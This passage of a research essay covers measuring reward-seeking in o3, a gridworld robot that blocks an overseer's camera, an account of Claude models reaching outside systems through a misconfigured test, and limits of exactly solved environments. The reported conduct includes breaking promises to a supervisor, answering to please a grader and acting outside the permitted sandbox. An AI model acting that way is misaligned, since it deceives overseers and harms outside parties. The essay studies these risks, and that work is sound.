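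*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers change what a model believes about the preferences of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. They call the model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour follows those beliefs. To instil the beliefs, they train the model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages that present the preferences as facts. They don't just state the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose whatever they think will look good.

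A model that reads that graders like a certain coding style may start to use it only because it infers that users like it too. Each set of documents therefore also describes a competing authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, as having the opposite preference. A second copy of the model gets documents with the two preferences swapped, and the difference between the copies shows which authority the model follows.

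The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. When the choice was between harmless coding styles, later versions sided more often with the grader against users and developers. Their preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

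| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The experiment resembles solving an environment, changing its reward and solving it again. A solver that maximised the grader's reward would go from breaking every promise to breaking none, a difference of 100 points. The late version came much closer to that difference than the early one. The late version's 9% is also a reason for caution about safety tests, since a model that keeps its promises because it expects the grader to reward honesty may break them when it expects the grader to reward something else.

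The measurement detects known differences between models. After OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on tests in training, its average shift towards the grader in one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. Kimi K2.5, which was also trained to cheat, shifted much less, consistent with its trainers' impression that it had learned the cheating less deeply. However, the trend varied between tasks, and the documents probably made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies of o3 broke fewer promises after reading them. The tested versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would get.

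Other signs are more direct but harder to interpret. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30–32% of cases and acted to earn a grader's reward in 39–42%. The models therefore sometimes did this without mentioning a grader, and reading their reasoning would not have caught those cases.

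Højmark and colleagues don't separate models that want approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both would look the same while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that their risks differ. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, so a solver could represent it by maximising reward up to the end of that episode. The solver would need a different reward and a longer horizon to represent an agent that wanted to avoid retraining.

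Reward-seeking may spread because it is useful in so many tasks. Suppose a training run has 100 kinds of task and 1,000 updates, ten for each kind. A trick that works in only one kind of task can be reinforced at most ten times, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000 updates. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect models to rely more on reward-seeking as developers scale up reinforcement learning. Adding new kinds of task may not prevent this, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well on them as a model with the goals its developers intended.

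## What a small environment leaves out

Solving an environment exactly is practical only when it has few states. A 4×4 grid with a robot and two boxes has 16 places for the robot and 105 ways to put the boxes on the other 15 squares, which makes 1,680 arrangements. Armstrong's 5×7 grid, with six boxes, has about 47 million. Both figures exclude arrangements with some boxes already in the hole.

The number of arrangements also grows quickly even if the grid stays the same size. Each additional yes-or-no fact, such as whether a door is locked, doubles it, so thirty such facts turn 1,680 arrangements into about 1.8 trillion. A real warehouse has far more than thirty, so anyone who solves a model of one has to leave most of them out and rely on premise C, that the omissions don't change which strategies work best.

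### What the agents can observe

An ordinary MDP, in which the agent sees the whole state, is the easy case, and the method's main limit there is the number of states. In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that solving such an MDP is *P-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Going from 1,680 states to 47 million makes each sweep of value iteration about 28,000 times longer, which an ordinary computer can handle.

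If the agent sees only part of the state, its best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. A robot that has four moves and receives one of two signals after each move has 8¹⁷, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible histories after 17 moves. A solver can replace each history with a *belief*, meaning a probability for every state, but nearly every history may lead to a different belief. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning a limited number of steps ahead under these conditions is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists expect such problems to have no polynomial-time method. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that, with no time limit and no discounting, no program can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given expected reward.

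Environments with several agents are harder still to solve when each agent has separate information, even if they all share the same reward. No agent knows what the others have observed, so the solver has to choose their complete plans together. With two possible signals, four possible actions and five moves, one agent has 31 situations in which it must choose a move, and 4³¹, or about 5 × 10¹⁸, possible plans. Two agents have about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of plans. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that this problem is complete for *NEXP*, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case.

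These are worst-case results, and a particular environment may be much easier. Garber and colleagues could solve their off-switch games because each lasts one round and has only a few possible observations. But the results give researchers a reason to choose environments in which the robot sees everything. Strategies such as testing whether an overseer is watching never appear in those environments, and exact solution can find them only in the very smallest environments where the robot's view is limited.

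### Options the author left out

Armstrong's robot can block the camera because his rules let a box obstruct the view. Adding a rule that ends the run whenever a box stands in the camera's line of sight would remove this strategy. The solver's plan would then be to deliver one box as intended, however far ahead it searched. It would never find a plan to turn the camera around or smear the lens, because the grid has no such actions.

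Every exact solution follows from the rules of its environment, so in one sense it restates the design. It can still be a discovery if the designer didn't foresee it. Armstrong described the camera-blocking plan in 2015, two years before publishing a solution, so the solver did not discover that plan. The solution did show how many steps of foresight the plan takes, which his description left out.

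Chess makes a better case for discovery, because its moves are few and familiar but combine in unexpected ways. *Endgame tables* list the best possible result for every position with only a few pieces. One table includes a seven-piece position in which White needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Another revealed a flaw in a chess problem by Erik Pogosyants, who intended White to win by castling with checkmate on the second move. He missed that White can also win by pushing a pawn, though this takes 33 moves. The same table does not contain his intended solution, because endgame tables leave out castling.

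To measure how much a solver discovers, a researcher could write down every strategy they expect before running the solver. Any strategy it returns that isn't on the list is a discovery, at least for that researcher.

One missing option can also affect situations far from where it would be used. A pawn that reaches the last row usually becomes a queen, but may become a rook, bishop or knight instead, and occasionally only one of these saves the game. According to Lichess' *Op1*, an article from a free chess website about a partial table for eight pieces, a program must solve 175 other eight-piece endings before it can solve king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. If pawns could become only queens, it would need to solve just 8. But some positions would then get the wrong result, and since the program works backwards, it would carry each error to earlier positions that depend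 on it.

The direction of the error depends on whose options are missing. If the author omits something the robot could do, the solver can only underestimate the reward available to the robot. If the author omits a way for people to respond, the solver may predict an exploit that would not benefit the robot. In the sensor example, suppose a foreman notices the covered sensor with probability q and stops the robot before it delivers anything. The value of the covering plan falls from 1.9 to −0.1 + 2(1 − q), which exceeds the honest plan's value of 1 only when q is below 0.45. When q is above 0.45, the honest plan is better, and solving a grid without the foreman wrongly predicts that the robot will cover the sensor.

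### Written and actual environments

Even an author who tries to list every option can be wrong about what the environment allows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes seven test runs in which the company's Claude models were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained access to real systems belonging to other organisations.

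A solver working from the written rules could not have predicted this at any planning depth, because the rules included no action that led outside the test. The testers did not know about the opening either. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and later found that the search had missed another set of transcripts.

The models could at least examine their surroundings, which a policy computed in advance cannot do. One of them spent significant time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but it doesn't blame only the misconfiguration. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, in ways that favoured continuing with the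 task.

To test newer models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one simulation, and two newer models did so in about 30%. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right this time, Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. A replica can copy everything about an incident except its real consequences, and a model's behaviour may depend on whether the consequences are real.

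The same problem affects any model that assumes that several barriers hold. If an environment relies on 20 independent assumptions, and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 82%. With a small grid, a researcher can drop each assumption in turn and solve the environment again. This takes 20 more solutions, and dropping every pair takes 190. The results show which barriers matter most, but only among those the researcher thought to write down.

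### Why endgame tables transfer

Chess endgame tables are small solved environments whose results hold exactly in the much larger full game. Programs build them by working backwards from checkmate, a method Richard Bellman proposed for chess in 1965.

Their most famous early result concerns two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Kling and Horwitz published a position in which they thought the side with the knight could draw, and later authorities agreed. According to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the chess endgame magazine EG, Ken Thompson's computer Belle showed that the bishops win from that position and from nearly every other. The win can take 66 moves. Thompson also overturned an older verdict, that queen against two bishops is a general draw. Stiller, who has computed endgames and written about their history, reports that Salvio held this view in 1634 and Lolli in 1763.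 This remained the accepted view until Thompson's analysis found a win in 71 moves.

These results apply to full games because full games reach the same positions. Once only two bishops, a knight and the kings are left, the 27 captured pieces no longer affect what can happen. The small environment is part of the large one, and only a capture leads out of it, to a position covered by a table for fewer pieces.

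A part of this kind can be useful even if it is tiny. The partial table that Lichess describes covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. These make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in practice. The game starts with eight such pairs of pawns, and at least one often survives. By solving the states that agents reach most often, researchers might also be able to cover much of what agents encounter in a large environment with a small table.

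Even in chess, the solved environment can differ from the real one. A player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but many tables ignore this rule, so some positions they list as wins are draws in a tournament. A table can account for the rule by including the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move in the state. FIDE, the governing body of chess, has also changed the limit, raising it to 75 moves for two bishops against a knight in 1988 and restoring 50 in 1992.

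Extrapolating from one size to the next is less reliable than looking up a position. The longest known win, counted up to a capture, promotion or checkmate, is 243 moves with six pieces and 517 with seven. A rule of thumb that each extra piece doubles the length suggested about 1,000 moves with eight. Marc Bourzutschky, who helped build the partial eight-piece table, had found wins of up to 584 moves by 2021, but he had searched only some of the endings.

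Chess players reach endgames in real games, but a real warehouse robot will never be in Armstrong's camera-blocking grid. We can therefore learn about warehouses from the grid only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. An AI agent in a sealed test would be in a closed environment, as a chess player is in an endgame, but the tests in Anthropic's account were not sealed.

### The small scope hypothesis

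Software engineers rely on a similar resemblance when they check designs. Alloy is a language for describing a design precisely. Its analyser searches every case up to a chosen size, the *scope*, for one that violates a claim about the design. For example, an engineer might claim that if every locker has one owner, then every person has one locker. Two lockers with the same owner refute this, so there is no need to check a thousand.

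The *small scope hypothesis* is that, as Momtahan puts it in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". Alloy users often choose very small scopes. In the online discussion *Larger scope to make sure?*, one participant suggests a scope of three to five objects of each kind and considers it highly unlikely, though not impossible, that a counterexample would need more.

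In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues deliberately planted faults in programs that describe a problem by logical rules and leave the computer to find the solutions. They found that a rather limited scope was sufficient for testing these programs. This supports the small-scope hypothesis for that kind of program, but planted faults are usually small changes to a correct program, and real faults may more often involve a mistake about what happens at large sizes.

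One such fault was in the Java programming language's standard method for searching a sorted list. The method added two positions in the list and halved the sum to find the middle. In a list with more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed the largest number the program could store, so a short list could not trigger the fault. Joshua Bloch, a software engineer, reported it in 2006, after it had been in Java's library for about nine years.

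But a small model can reveal this fault if its limit on stored numbers is also small. If the largest number it can store is 7, the search can fail in a list of six entries, because it may have to add positions 3 and 5, and 8 is over the limit. Safeguards have to be scaled down in the same way. If a real overseer can review 1,000 actions a day and an agent can take a million, a grid with ten actions needs an overseer who can't review all ten.

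Lecture slides from the University of Washington call the hypothesis unproven and note that a bounded check can miss counterexamples. For some claims, mathematicians can remove this doubt with a *small model theorem*. Momtahan explains that such a theorem gives a threshold scope, and a claim with no counterexample at that size has none at any size. The turnpike theorem does something similar for planning depth in a discounted MDP. Neither theorem covers objects and actions that the author left out altogether.

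The camera-blocking exploit fits the hypothesis well. It needs at least two boxes, since a robot with one box has nothing more to gain after delivering it, and two are enough in Farquhar and colleagues' 4×4 grid. But if blocking the camera took three boxes, the robot would need a fourth to deliver while those three stayed in place. A researcher who stopped at two or three boxes would then find no exploit.

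The analogy with software is also weaker because a grid leaves out whole kinds of things, such as foremen, that can change what happens to the things it keeps. An Alloy user who checks five lockers instead of 5,000 changes only the number of lockers and keeps the same rules, so a counterexample with two lockers refutes the general claim about lockers. An exploit in a grid shows only that a real warehouse could have the same weakness, and somebody still has to check whether it does.

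### How much a policy depends on its environment

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove a theorem measuring how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. If an observer knows the states, the actions and the reward, but not what the actions do, then learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

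Suppose an agent can press left or right in each of two states, A and B, and B has the higher reward. In both states the best button is the one more likely to lead to B. If the optimal policy is to press left in A and right in B, the observer learns one yes-or-no fact about each state, or two bits. The formula gives the same answer, since 2 log₂ 2 = 2.

The general proof has two parts. First, almost every environment has a single optimal policy, because a tie requires an exact coincidence between probabilities. Second, each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. If left is the best button in state A, swapping the effects of the two buttons there makes right the best, so neither button can be best more often than the other. There are mⁿ possible policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible environments to a share of 1/mⁿ, which is n log m bits of information.

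For a table with 1,680 states and four actions, the formula gives 3,360 bits. For 47 million states, it gives about 94 million bits, or 12 megabytes. No policy table of that size could carry more information, because n log m bits are enough to write down the whole table. So the theorem implies that every entry in an optimal table gives new information to an observer who knows nothing about how the world works.

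That degree of ignorance is a strong assumption. Harwood and colleagues treat all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, although they prove the same result for any starting belief that doesn't favour one action over another. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, has no memory and never chooses at random, and that rewards depend only on states. The result covers discounted, average and, with a minor condition, finite-horizon rewards. It does not cover policies that are only close to optimal, which they leave for future work.

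Gridworlds fit these assumptions poorly. An observer who knows that "up" moves the robot up already knows most of what the table could reveal. Ties are also common in grids, because two routes often have the same length. The theorem doesn't need to cover ties because they almost never occur among randomly drawn probabilities. The 3,360 bits are therefore an upper bound for the 4×4 grid, and the real figure is probably much lower.

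The theorem does not address whether a policy transfers to another environment, but its assumptions suggest a way to think about the question. Suppose a researcher draws two environments independently under those assumptions and uses the first one's optimal policy in the second. In each state, the policy picks the best of the m actions with probability 1/m, the same as a random guess. With four actions and 1,680 states, it would pick the best action in about 420 states. Real environments have more in common than two random ones, but a policy can transfer only because of what they share.

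General patterns can hold in more environments because they are less specific. A statement that is true in a share f of environments carries log₂(1/f) bits of information. The full list of best actions is right in only one environment in mⁿ. A pattern such as "disable the check before exceeding the limit" might hold in three quarters of the environments that have a check, and would then carry only 0.4 bits. This is a reason to expect patterns to transfer better than exact lists of actions, but it doesn't show which ones will. To find out, a researcher could move the camera, change the number of boxes and redraw the walls, then solve each version and count how many each pattern holds in.

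Chess players look for such patterns in endgame tables. From ten computer-generated solutions of two bishops against a knight, EG worked out that the win has five phases. White's first 11 or 12 moves hardly varied. In the third phase, White always drove the defender out of Kling and Horwitz's position with a similar manoeuvre, although the bishops stood on different squares. The fourth phase takes about 23 moves. EG could describe both sides' aims in this phase, but it found White's moves in no book, and they were sometimes of "excruciating slowness and mystery".
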